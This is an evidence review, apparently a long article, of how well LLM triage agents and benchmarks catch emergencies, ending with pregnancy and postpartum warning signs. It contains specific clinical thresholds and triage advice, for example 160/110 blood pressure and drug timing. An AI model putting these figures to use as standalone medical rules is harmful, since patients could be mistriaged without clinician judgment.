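Kim and colleagues also applied fixed cutoffs to the same readings, such as a systolic pressure above 140 or a weight gain of more than a kilogram in a day. The cutoffs flagged 102 of the 104 readings that needed action within a day, while Sentinel flagged 92. However, the cutoffs also raised 148 false alarms, compared with Sentinel's 52, and classified every emergency as only urgent.

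Leaving aside that last weakness, a clinic that chose Sentinel over the cutoffs would accept ten more misses to avoid 96 false alarms. On these readings, that is a good trade only if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Many clinicians would consider a miss much worse than that. But the cutoffs flagged more than half of all readings. Staff who get that many alerts may stop reading them, so the cutoffs' miss rate in practice could be well above 2 in 104.

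A second set of rules compared each reading with the patient's readings from the previous 30 days. It rated 18 of the 24 emergencies "monitor" or "not an issue", because a patient whose blood pressure is always dangerously high looks normal by that standard. An agent that reads the same history could make the same mistake, although Sentinel mostly didn't.

In the consistency test, Sentinel gave the same answer all five times for 83 of the 100 readings. These readings were much milder than those in the main test, with about 10% of the answers emergency or urgent, compared with 33%. The overall agreement (a kappa of 0.85) therefore mostly reflects readings that needed no action. Agreement was highest for "not an issue" (0.92) and lowest for "urgent" (0.62). For emergencies it was 0.80, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.00.

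### Did it beat every clinician?

Kim and colleagues state in their abstract that the agent outperformed every individual clinician, both on emergencies and on all readings that needed action within a day. To test this, they marked each reviewer against the other two who had rated the same reading, keeping only readings where those two agreed. They then marked Sentinel against the same pairs:

| Reviewer | Emergencies caught: reviewer | Sentinel | Emergency or urgent caught: reviewer | Sentinel |
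|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Physician 2 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 22 | 19 of 22 |
| Physician 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 16 of 26 | 23 of 26 |
| Nurse practitioner 1 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 16 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Nurse practitioner 2 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Nurse practitioner 3 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Total | 24 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 107 of 154 | 140 of 154 |

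The second half of the claim is wrong, since nurse practitioner 2 caught 20 of 21 cases and Sentinel caught 19. The same nurse practitioner had by far the lowest score on emergencies, with seven not labeled as such, but must have rated at least six of those seven urgent, having missed only one of the 21 cases overall. This reviewer rarely used the top label but still wanted someone to call nearly all of these patients within a day.

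The repeated counting also makes the totals for emergencies less informative than they look. A unanimous emergency counts three times, while a split vote counts only once, for the reviewer who disagreed. The 24 emergencies produced 40 counts, so eight were unanimous and 16 were split. The clinicians' 24 successes are the eight unanimous emergencies counted three times, and their 16 misses are the 16 split votes. Their "sensitivity" of 60% therefore measures how often they agreed with one another, and can't show that the reviewer who disagreed was wrong.

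Sentinel caught all eight unanimous emergencies, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 31% on such cases. The one emergency it missed was a case on which the reviewers split, and nurse practitioner 1 had also chosen a lower level. On the other 15 split votes, it sided with the two reviewers who saw an emergency. The comparison establishes at most this tendency, which is useful in a safety net.

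The clinicians and Sentinel also worked under different conditions. The clinicians rated isolated readings from a prepared summary, and their median times ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. They had no time limit, but they weren't responsible for these patients' care. Sentinel took a median of 95 seconds and gathered its own data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of the gap.

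### Marking an agent by majority vote

The three reviewers behind each vote were unanimous on 42.8% of the readings, and any two of them chose the same level 59.7% of the time. One reviewer called 0.8% of readings emergencies, and another called 16% of them that. When the reviewers rated 20 of their own readings again, they matched their earlier answers between 55% and 95% of the time. Sentinel agreed with individual reviewers 62.1% of the time on average, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.

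Some of Sentinel's apparent errors are therefore probably mistakes by the majority of reviewers. For example, two or more reviewers rated a weight of 72.05 kg from an 87-year-old woman "not an issue". Sentinel found that she had left hospital the day before, was taking a drug to remove excess fluid, and had weighed between 66.75 and 68.8 kg until recently. It rated the reading urgent because the gain suggested that fluid was building up. Two physicians later reviewed the case, and one rated it urgent and the other an emergency.

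That second review covered only the 17 cases in which Sentinel had rated a reading at least two levels above the majority. Working separately, one physician endorsed the majority's lower rating in two cases and the other in one. After discussing the cases, they endorsed it in none. Kim and colleagues present this as a 100% "non-overtriage" rate, but the physicians fully agreed with Sentinel in 11 of the 17 cases. In the other six, they settled on a level between Sentinel's and the majority's.

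The physicians could also read Sentinel's full reasoning while they decided. A fluent argument for danger that includes data may well persuade a reader to raise the rating, and the study design can't separate that effect from Sentinel being right. Physicians did not review the other 88 over-triaged readings. Two LLMs sorted all 105 over-triaged readings into types of disagreement, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was the model that had made the decisions.

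No physician reviewed any of the 38 under-triaged readings, so the review could reclassify Sentinel's false alarms as correct but could not confirm a miss or find a new one. A fairer review would mix over-triaged and under-triaged readings with ones where Sentinel and the clinicians agreed, and would hide Sentinel's decisions from the reviewers. The six clinicians whose votes set the standard were also co-authors of the study, although they rated the readings without seeing Sentinel's decisions.

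Hospital admissions and deaths in the following days would have been a better check than another opinion. Kim and colleagues considered such follow-up impractical for isolated past readings and plan a study that follows patients forward in time.

The reported miss rate can depend as much on how a study defines a miss as on who judges the cases. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate counted only under-triage that could cause harm, which may account for much of the difference.

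### Why Sentinel erred in the middle

Sentinel agreed with the reference standard least often on the two middle levels, "monitor" and "urgent". ChatGPT Health was most accurate on the middle levels, with 93% and 77% correct, and least accurate on the highest and lowest. This difference probably comes more from the tests than from the systems.

An agent can rate a case too high or too low if the correct triage level is in the middle, but it can err in only one direction if the correct level is the highest or lowest. The Mount Sinai team offset this by writing vignettes with one clear answer and keeping the borderline ones separate. In the Sentinel test, a two-to-one vote between "monitor" and "urgent" counted as a clear answer.

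The cases at each end of the scale also differed. Sentinel's lowest level included many unremarkable measurements from routine monitoring, while ChatGPT Health's home-care patients all had a health complaint.

The 24 emergencies in the Sentinel test included patients with blood pressures of 202/95 and 80/57, and the fixed cutoffs flagged all 24. The asthma and diabetes patients in the ChatGPT Health test had no such dramatic signs. The Sentinel test hardly tested the main argument for agents, because it didn't include patients like the woman with the headache, whose message contains nothing alarming.

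Instructions probably mattered as well. Sentinel was instructed to choose "emergency" when an immediate risk was uncertain but possible, which helps explain why it raised 23 or 24 of the 80 urgent readings to that level. By contrast, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent of two acceptable levels 60.8% of the time.

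### Replays of emergency department records

Much larger studies have used real patient records to test LLMs that aren't agents and that receive the whole case as one block of text. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The reference standard was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned each patient at the time.

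The models' agreement with the physicians was moderate at best. Weighted kappa was 0.467 for DeepSeek v3.1, 0.465 for Gemini 2.5, 0.402 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.176 for GPT-5 in its instant mode. On average, each of the seven models chose a more urgent level than the physicians did. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

Nedos and colleagues published no under-triage rates by ESI level, so their study, despite its size, doesn't show how often the models missed emergencies. The average bias they did publish can mislead. Instant GPT-5 had the worst agreement of the seven models but the smallest bias, at 0.15 of a level, because its errors in the two directions largely canceled out. It also recognized fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted to hospital. Claude Sonnet 4 recognized about three-quarters, but it often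 sent patients who belonged in the shock room, where the sickest go, to internal medicine.

The team also excluded answers in the wrong format, which in a working department would leave patients without a triage level. These answers ranged from 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 in its thinking mode to 9.6% for DeepSeek.

*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, by Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, found the same weakness in even older Claude models. On 2,000 American emergency records, no model was accurate on the most severe levels, although none confused the most critical patients with the least serious. The team also let Claude 3.5 Sonnet draw on abstracts of medical papers. With vital signs available, this raised the share of records given the correct level from 64.4% to 65.8%. But the share given either the correct level or one level too cautious fell from 82.4% to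 77.2%, so using the abstracts probably made the model less safe.

How a developer structures the task may matter more than which model they choose. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested models on records of 16,107 consecutive adult walk-in visits to a German emergency department. The models' agreement with the nurses ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and only a prompt that led the model through the decision step by step scored near the top of that range. Answers also varied substantially between repeated runs in 23% of the cases tested.

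These three studies scored the models on their agreement with triage staff, so a model would lose points for catching a patient the staff had missed.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) used both kinds of reference standard on one set of patients. Its system runs DeepSeek-V3 through five fixed stages, so it is a workflow rather than an agent. It looks up Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar past cases before choosing a triage level. Judged against the consensus of senior nurses, the system under-triaged 3 of 236 patients, compared with 4 for DeepSeek-V3 without the lookups. The lookups mainly reduced over-triage, from 68 patients to 30.

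The system was then scored against what happened to 226 of these patients. It had recognized 124 of the 130 who had a serious course, while the nurses who originally triaged them had recognized 117, with about the same rate of false alarms. The system therefore missed 4.6% of serious cases (with an interval of about 2% to 10%), and the nurses missed 10%. This is better evidence than Sentinel's comparison with clinicians, because the nurses were doing their real job and both sets of decisions were checked against later events. But the difference is seven patients at one hospital. More than half of the sample also counted as serious, so the result is little evidence of how the system handles emergencies that occur once in thousands of visits.

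In children, whether staff or software performs better can depend on the standard used. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used physicians' triage levels as the standard, which nurses matched for 53.1% of children and ChatGPT 4o matched for 76.1%. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* used outcomes instead. An LLM read the notes of two children and picked the sicker one. It identified the child who needed admission 85% of the time, while the staff's ESI levels did so 91% of the time. The LLM did at least as well as the ESI levels at predicting deaths and long stays in intensive care.

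These averages don't show that the same LLM often failed to recognize when an adolescent was sicker than an infant. It was right in about half of those comparisons, no better than chance, but in nearly 90% of those where the infant was sicker.

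## Tests of multi-step work: asking, ordering, finding and acting

Two agents can assign the same wrong urgency for different reasons. For example, one might never look up the blood pressure, while the other finds 162/104 and does nothing about it. A developer would have to fix these errors differently, so several recent tests score the steps leading to the decision. Most of these tests ask for a diagnosis or a treatment plan rather than a triage level, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate. However, they show what a system fails to ask, order or recommend better than a single label does.

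### A case file that answers questions

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

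*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the test runs. The team, all from Microsoft, turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to one final diagnosis. An LLM called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding, such as the result of a complete blood count, only in reply to a specific request.

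Players often order tests that the real doctors never ran. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result wasn't available, so players could tell they were on the wrong track. It now gives an invented result that fits the rest of the case, without labelling it as invented. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

Another LLM marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When physicians re-marked 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the LLM on five, and in four of those they thought its marking was too strict.

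MAI-DxO itself is a single LLM playing five roles. One role ranks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work. In the 2025 version, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, the main benefit of the roles was to save money:

| | Correct diagnosis | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
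| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

That saving could be dangerous in triage. A scan for bleeding around the brain is expensive and usually finds nothing, so the role assigned to challenge low-yield tests might well block it. In the *Science* study, a cost-optimized version got 81% of the hard cases right, only two points below the best result. But average accuracy doesn't show whether the additional missed cases included conditions that could kill within hours.

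At 83% accuracy, the system got about 52 of the 304 hard cases wrong. Not every wrong diagnosis is a missed emergency, since a system that mistakes one dangerous infection for another would still send the patient to hospital. The result also doesn't show that the system is better than a hospital because, as EconoTimes points out, Microsoft compared it with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams who would normally take on such cases.

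### Four patients who get worse while the agent thinks

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced, in BodyInteract, a 3D patient simulator for training medical staff. The clock keeps running while the model generates a response, and untreated patients can deteriorate. In Microsoft's test, by contrast, the patient stays stable and every result arrives immediately. The agent looked at screenshots, listened to lung sounds and chose from the same menus as human users, although a helper program did the clicking. An institute at the Wharton School funded the work, and BodyInteract supplied records of 14,691 student sessions for comparison.

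A run succeeds if the user stabilizes the patient and completes the required steps. It fails if 20 minutes pass first or if the user makes a critical error, meaning one that severely endangers the patient. The agent played each of the four cases 60 times:

| Case | Student sessions | Students succeeded | Students ran out of time | Students made a critical error | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
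| Low blood sugar, at home | 78 | 94.9% | 4 | 0 | 60 of 60 |
| Pneumonia | 2,175 | 77.9% | 454 | 27 | 53 of 60 |
| Stroke | 11,553 | 94.3% | 587 | 74 | 118 of 120, with heart failure |
| Heart failure | 885 | 52.3% | 411 | 11 | (see stroke) |

(The combined figure for stroke and heart failure follows from the published total for the three hospital cases.)

On the three hospital cases, the agent succeeded in 95.0% of runs and the students in 89.3%. These figures understate the gap, because 79% of the students' sessions used the fairly easy stroke case. If students had played the three cases equally often, they would have succeeded about 75% of the time.

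The agent lost the patient or ran out of time in 9 of its 240 runs, seven of them in the pneumonia case. Meincke and colleagues say that timeouts were the main cause in that case, but they don't say how many of the nine runs ended in a critical error. Students made a critical error in only 0.8% of sessions. Even if the agent had made none in 240 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, so the study can't show whether it was more or less dangerous than the students. The speed comparison is also unfair to the students. The agent took 303 seconds on average and the students 484, but the students had to find their way through the menus. An emergency physician who tried the heart failure case ran out of time, mostly because of the menus.

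The pneumonia case also shows that a diagnosis score can be a poor substitute for a triage score. The agent named the expected diagnosis in only 55% of runs, compared with 94% for students. It often chose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reasoning that the patient's pneumonia had already led to it. The simulator marked this as wrong, but a triage nurse would probably not treat sepsis as less urgent than pneumonia.

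All four patients were seriously unwell, so the simulation did not penalise agents for treating everyone as an emergency. It measures how well an agent treats a patient in danger, but gives almost no evidence on whether the agent could identify that patient in a queue.

The agent also carried out only 22% of the recommended conversation with the patient across the hospital cases, compared with 62% for students. In the pneumonia case, it started several treatments before speaking to the patient. This did little harm in a simulated emergency room, where monitors and tests supplied most of the information it needed. But a patient writing from home has no monitor, and an agent with the same habit could easily miss a fact it can get only by asking.

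The evidence from Meincke and colleagues also doesn't support their conclusion that the agent's confidence was well calibrated, or their suggestion that emergency departments could use it to sort patients. At several points in each run, the agent assigned probabilities to four possible diagnoses. Whenever it gave the true diagnosis at least 60%, its answer was always right. But the agent's answer is the diagnosis with the highest probability, so any diagnosis above 50% is automatically the answer. The same result would hold for any model, however overconfident. A useful check would group all the runs, including those with wrong answers, by the agent's confidence in its own answer.

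### Finding the fact, then doing something about it

*ART*, *ESL-Bench* and Liu and colleagues found that agents working in health records can overlook data, search the wrong time window or fail to carry out the right action. These tests cover record work in general, so a clinic can't use them to determine which of these failures would make it miss the most emergencies.

In 2026, Ferber and colleagues described in *Nature* an agent that worked on something closer to triage. It handled more than 500 emergency department cases and did better than physicians on a matched subset. Sivanathan and colleagues object that the researchers took the patients' histories from discharge summaries and excluded visits with incomplete documentation. Clinicians write discharge summaries after someone has asked the questions and learned which answers mattered. A test built on them can still show whether an agent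 uses a fact correctly, but it makes the fact much easier to find.

Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a test of whether LLMs stop too early, using 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the LLMs were very good at identifying the cause, including bleeding around the brain. The researchers then progressively removed the history. When 20% was left, the models identified only 13.8% of cases as ones they couldn't yet decide, up from 5.2% with the full history, and their lists of possible causes didn't get longer.

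Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't reliably improve its diagnoses. In another study that the article cites, prompting models to gather more history lowered their diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. Part of the difficulty is that two facts may matter only in combination, so a system that always asks the single most informative next question can do worse than one that plans ahead.

The headache after birth roughly fits this pattern. Most headaches in the week after a birth are harmless, and a single high reading on a home blood pressure cuff is fairly common, so asking about either a recent birth or blood pressure doesn't look especially valuable by itself. A system that picks one question at a time might ask about the pain instead. Considering the answers in pairs would show that a recent birth and a high reading together make the headache much more worrying.

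Finding the right fact helps a patient only if someone has time to act on it. Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, simulated the queue at a district hospital in India, with 368 invented patients and six doctors. The agent system read patients' histories and rechecked everyone in the queue every five minutes. It moved about 111 patients per session to a higher urgency, and the "high" group (the second most urgent) grew from 36 to about 178. Patients in that group waited 52 minutes on average. The much smaller "high" group waited about one minute under simple rules applied once at registration, and 32 minutes with no triage.

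The rules also got 100% of critical patients to a doctor within ten minutes, compared with 94.2% for the agent system. This comparison favors the rules, because their figure covers only the 13 patients whose symptoms looked critical, while the agent system's covers about 25, including patients whose danger showed only in their history. The main runs used a stand-in program instead of a live LLM, so they don't measure how well an LLM would find such patients. But they illustrate how flagging many patients as critical can delay care for the sickest among them.

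### What the models leave out

An agent can also harm a patient even when everything it says is correct. Fluids and rest are reasonable suggestions for the woman with the headache, but the agent fails to tell her to go to hospital. This is an error of omission, as opposed to an error of commission, such as recommending a dangerous drug.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 LLMs on 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, the team listed possible tests, drugs, referrals and other actions, 4,249 in all. Specialists rated how much harm would come from taking or omitting each action, and the team compared the models' recommendations with those ratings. The models received each question all at once and had nothing to look up, so the benchmark tests how well they choose actions, not how well they search for information.

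The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best did so in about 9%. By this measure, every model was safer than a control that only recommended reassurance, which made such errors in about 29% of cases. The control's error rate gives a rough idea of how many of the 100 patients needed something important done.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors but only 50.2% of all harmful errors. Sivanathan and colleagues and the abstract of the NOHARM paper both give the 76.6% as a share of errors in general, not just severe ones. When a control picked actions at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions. Much of the 76.6% therefore comes from the cases themselves, in which leaving something out tends to be the more serious mistake. The remaining 13 points or so reflect how the models behave.

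The models recommended between 5 and 14 actions per case on average, and those that recommended more didn't make fewer harmful errors. The best models did better mainly because they left out fewer necessary tests.

Omissions are also hard for a reviewer to notice, because the text contains nothing wrong. A nurse who checks an agent's messages for bad advice could approve the one about fluids and rest. Giving the nurse a short list of things that must appear, such as a blood pressure reading for every headache after a birth, would be safer.

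Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases using ordinary references but no AI. On an index that weights errors by severity, the best LLM scored 9.7 points above the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points below them. Developers have since replaced most of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the ranking is out of date.

### When a second model catches the miss

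Wu and colleagues also tried having one model draft the advice and one or two others revise it to prevent harm. The five best chains of three models scored 8.0 points higher on the safety index than the five best single models. Some of this gain may be luck, because the team tried far more combinations than single models, and the top five of a larger group tend to score higher. This problem doesn't affect their finding that, among chains of three, those that mixed models from different companies tended to be safer than those that used the same model three times.

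A little algebra shows why the mix matters. Suppose two models each miss a share *m* of emergencies, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if both models miss exactly the same patients). The share of emergencies that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

Dividing by *m* gives the share of the first model's misses that the second also makes. Subtracting that from one gives the share that the second model catches:

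(1 − *ρ*)(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | First model's misses caught by the second | Emergencies missed by both, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

The formula assumes that an alarm from either model is enough. This rule also increases the number of false alarms, as does acting on the most urgent of several runs. In a chain where the second model makes the final decision, it can overrule a correct alarm from the first, so the pair may miss emergencies that the first model would have caught alone.

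Models from different companies can still make similar mistakes, as they did in the interview study by Srirag and colleagues. The five roles in MAI-DxO are an extreme case, because one LLM plays them all. The role that argues against the leading theory can point out evidence the others ignored, but it has no information that they lack.

What the second model reads probably matters at least as much as who built it. If the first agent never opened the records of the patient's hospital visits and passes on a summary that mentions only a headache, the second model will have the same gap. It has a much better chance of catching the problem if it starts from the patient's message and searches the record itself. A clinic could also use a fixed rule as the second check, such as an alert for any patient who recently gave birth and has a systolic blood pressure above 150. The rule wouldn't make an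 LLM's typical mistakes, but it would also depend on the reading being in the record.

### Patients who don't mention the decisive fact

Sivanathan and colleagues have a more basic objection to most of this evidence. Real patients leave out facts because they don't know they matter, whereas an actor or program playing a patient has a script written with the diagnosis in mind.

The low blood sugar case at Wharton fits this description closely. If the agent asks the patient how she feels, she says that she is weak and diabetic, and asks it to check her glucose. Microsoft's test is less open to the objection, since the gatekeeper gives information only when asked. But its replies are always accurate and in clinical language, and the opening lines draw on an article by doctors who already knew the diagnosis. One case opens with more information than most patients would send to a clinic: a man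 in a hospital in Argentina has a fever, failing lungs, shadows on his chest scan and a measured red-cell level.

The objection is somewhat weaker for an agent that can see in the woman's record that she recently gave birth. It still applies fully if the record lacks this information, for instance because she gave birth at a hospital that uses a different system. The agent then has to realize that the record may be incomplete and ask her.

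Before anyone allows a system to triage patients by itself, Sivanathan and colleagues want tests that meet three requirements:

1. The test should withhold information on purpose and vary how much is missing, while the testers know the true diagnosis and the right level of care.
2. It should score what matters for safety. This includes under-triage of dangerous conditions, how soon the system reaches a safe decision, and whether it defers when it knows too little. Unnecessary referrals should count against it as well.
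3. The testers should validate the simulator. Clinicians shouldn't be able to tell its transcripts from real ones, dangerous conditions should be as frequent and varied as in life, and scores should predict results with real patients.

None of the three main tests here meets all of them:

| Test | Withholds facts until asked | Scores missed dangers | Shown to predict real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
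| Microsoft's interactive cases | Yes | No, it scores diagnosis and cost | No |
| Wharton simulation | Partly | Partly, since every patient is ill | No |
| NOHARM | No | Yes, as severe omissions | No |

The first two requirements are fairly easy to meet. A team could take the gatekeeper from Microsoft's test, have it answer in a patient's words with some facts forgotten or played down, and score the urgency instead of the diagnosis. The third is much harder, because checking that a simulator predicts rare misses takes many real emergencies, and people built simulators because those cases are scarce.

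The list also lacks a comparison with staff. Nurses and doctors fail to ask the decisive question too, and a clinic choosing between an agent and its present triage needs to know how both do on the same incomplete histories. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients, who may leave things out, will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently. But if the researchers only measure how often the system and the physicians agree, they will not detect misses caused by facts a patient tells neither of them.

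## Pregnancy and the weeks after birth

Many warning signs of an emergency in pregnancy are also common in healthy pregnancies. Headaches, swollen feet, breathlessness and abdominal pain are usually harmless, but a headache or swelling can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, breathlessness can come from a blood clot in the lungs, and abdominal pain can come from an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb. The facts a triage system needs to distinguish harmless cases from dangerous ones are often missing from the message, and sometimes from the record too.

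### Common symptoms, uncommon emergencies

The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Pre-eclampsia* (2025) estimates that pre-eclampsia affects 3% to 8% of women who give birth. It belongs to a group of blood pressure disorders that killed about 42,000 women in 2023. Some women with pre-eclampsia have no symptoms. *Hypertensive Disorders of Pregnancy*, a guide for emergency clinicians, reports that about half of women with the condition have no risk factors. An agent that looked further only when it found a risk factor would therefore miss about half of the cases.

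Ectopic pregnancy affects around 1 in 100 pregnancies, according to *Ectopic pregnancy and miscarriage* (2019), a leaflet from NICE, which writes guidelines for the British health service. The leaflet also describes some pain or bleeding in early pregnancy as fairly common and often no cause for concern. In *Symptoms and signs of ectopic pregnancy and initial assessment*, NICE warns clinicians that unusual presentations are common and can resemble a stomach complaint or a urinary infection. About a third of women with an ectopic pregnancy have no known risk factors. Deaths are rare, at 0.2 per 1,000 ectopic pregnancies, but *NICE Guidance*, a summary of the guideline, links about two-thirds of these deaths to substandard care.

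Lung clots are much rarer. *Venous Thromboembolism and Pregnancy* (Nwachukwu and Gaddh, 2026) cites a Swedish study that found 49.3 cases per 100,000 deliveries, or about 1 in 2,000. Clinicians can't identify these clots reliably from symptoms, so NHS Scotland's *pulmonary embolism in pregnancy* requires objective testing whenever they suspect one. An agent that only exchanges messages can't rule out a clot, but it can send the woman for testing.

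These base rates determine how hard each emergency is to test for. Showing that a miss rate is below 1% takes 299 dangerous cases without a miss, and the table gives roughly how many pregnancies would produce that many:

| Emergency | Base rate | Needed for 299 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-eclampsia | 3% to 8% of women who give birth | 3,700 to 10,000 births |
| Ectopic pregnancy | About 1.1% of pregnancies | 27,000 pregnancies |
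| Lung clot | About 0.05% of deliveries | 606,000 deliveries |

A large hospital group could collect the pre-eclampsia cases in a year or so, but hardly any single health service could collect the lung clot cases that quickly. These rates are per pregnancy or birth, not per message. A woman may write to her clinic many times during pregnancy, mostly about routine matters, so the share of messages that describe one of these emergencies could be far lower. The share will be higher among messages about sudden breathlessness.

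Some questions that a patient can answer at home do help separate dangerous symptoms from ordinary ones. CDC's *Urgent Maternal Warning Signs and Symptoms*, a list from the US public health agency, contrasts the slight swelling that most pregnant women get with swelling that makes it hard to bend the fingers or fully open the eyes. Nausea becomes a warning sign when a woman can't drink for more than 8 hours or eat for more than 24. An agent could ask about each of these in one message.

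### The blood pressure that changes the urgency

After 20 weeks of pregnancy, and for six weeks after birth, high blood pressure can be an emergency even if the woman feels well. ACOG's *Urgent Care* (2025), a flowchart from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists for walk-in clinics, tells staff to repeat any reading of 140/90 or above after 15 minutes. ACOG's *Elevated Blood Pressure in Pregnancy & Up to 6 Weeks Postpartum* calls for immediate transport to hospital if a woman at that level also has a severe headache, blurred vision or pain in the upper abdomen. At 160/110, she needs transport and blood pressure drugs whether or not she has symptoms. Either number is enough, so the woman with the headache meets this higher threshold because her systolic pressure, the first number, is 162.

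ACOG's *Emergent Therapy for Acute-Onset, Severe Hypertension* recommends giving blood pressure drugs within 30 to 60 minutes of confirming a severe reading, to reduce the risk of a stroke. That leaves little time for the case to wait in a queue. An agent that finds a home reading of 162/104 from the previous evening could ask the woman to measure again, but it should page a clinician at the same time instead of waiting for her reply.

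Sources give different end dates for the danger because they describe different conditions. Seizures from pre-eclampsia can occur up to six weeks after birth and, rarely, later. The risk of clots is highest in the last third of pregnancy and the first six weeks after birth, although *A Comprehensive Review of Risk Factors and Thrombophilia Evaluation in Venous Thromboembolism* describes an increase of up to 60-fold lasting three months. The CDC's warning signs cover a year, partly because they include thoughts of self-harm.

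This affects how far back an agent should ask about pregnancy. Staff using ACOG's flowchart ask, "Are you pregnant or have you been pregnant in the last 6 weeks?" A woman who gave birth eight weeks ago and now has chest pain would truthfully answer no. An agent can just as easily ask about the past year, then use when she gave birth to judge which conditions are likely.

Reassurance is also riskier in these months. *Postpartum Sense-Making and AI in a Fragmented Care System* (Freed and Mishevska, 2026) argues that telling a woman her experience is "normal postpartum" can help her but can also play down a problem that needs care. It cites a 2026 survey in which 51% of American women aged 18 to 44 said they would turn first to a chatbot, social media or a search engine with an urgent breastfeeding concern. It is a position paper and does not measure how often such reassurance goes wrong.

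### A pregnancy that nobody mentions

A triage system can apply these thresholds only if it knows about the pregnancy. The patient may not mention it, either because she sees no connection with a headache or because she wants to keep it private. The CDC asks women to tell staff about any pregnancy in the past year, but a woman who doesn't know it matters is unlikely to do so.

A woman with an ectopic pregnancy may also not know she is pregnant, as Patient.info's *Ectopic pregnancy* explains, so she may sincerely answer "no" when asked. NICE therefore advises clinicians to consider offering a pregnancy test to women of reproductive age even when their symptoms are vague. An agent can't run the test, but it can recommend one and ask when her last period was. It should record "says she is not pregnant" rather than "not pregnant", since the next agent or nurse may treat the shorter note as a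 fact.

The record can also be wrong. If it still lists a woman as 30 weeks pregnant days after she gave birth prematurely, an agent will apply the rules for bleeding during pregnancy instead of those for bleeding after birth.

Sometimes a question implies that the patient is pregnant without saying so. In *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025), an expert described a patient with severe breathlessness, high blood pressure and "two heart tones" on an ultrasound device, then asked which drug of a certain class to give. The second heartbeat was the baby's, and drugs of that class can harm a fetus. The model recommended one and gave a dose. It listed pregnancy among the general reasons to avoid the drug but didn't identify this patient as pregnant.

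LLMs often fail to ask for missing information. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of general triage, included 74 points in conversations at which the right response was to ask for more information. The 11 models tested did so in only 19.0% of 814 decisions. A prompt that emphasized safety raised this to 33.5%, but it also raised the share of decisions that went straight to non-urgent advice, from about 35% to 42%. The additional requests for information seem to have mostly replaced other kinds of wrong answers. A developer who writes "ask if anything is missing" into the instructions therefore shouldn't assume that the agent will ask about pregnancy. It is safer to have the program ask every woman of reproductive age with one of the four symptoms whether she is or might be pregnant.

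### Scales for two patients

Maternity units use their own triage scales. In the United States, the Association of Women's Health, Obstetric and Neonatal Nurses publishes the five-level Maternal Fetal Triage Index. Many British units use the Birmingham Symptom-specific Obstetric Triage System. In that system, a midwife assesses each woman within 15 minutes of arrival, follows a separate chart for each common complaint, and assigns one of four color-coded levels.

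These scales cover things that a general scale leaves to the nurse's judgment, including the baby's condition and labor. A woman whose baby has moved less since the morning may have normal vital signs and no pain, so little in a general scale would give her priority over an ordinary visit, yet the CDC lists reduced movement as a reason to seek care immediately. In labor, severe pain may be normal.

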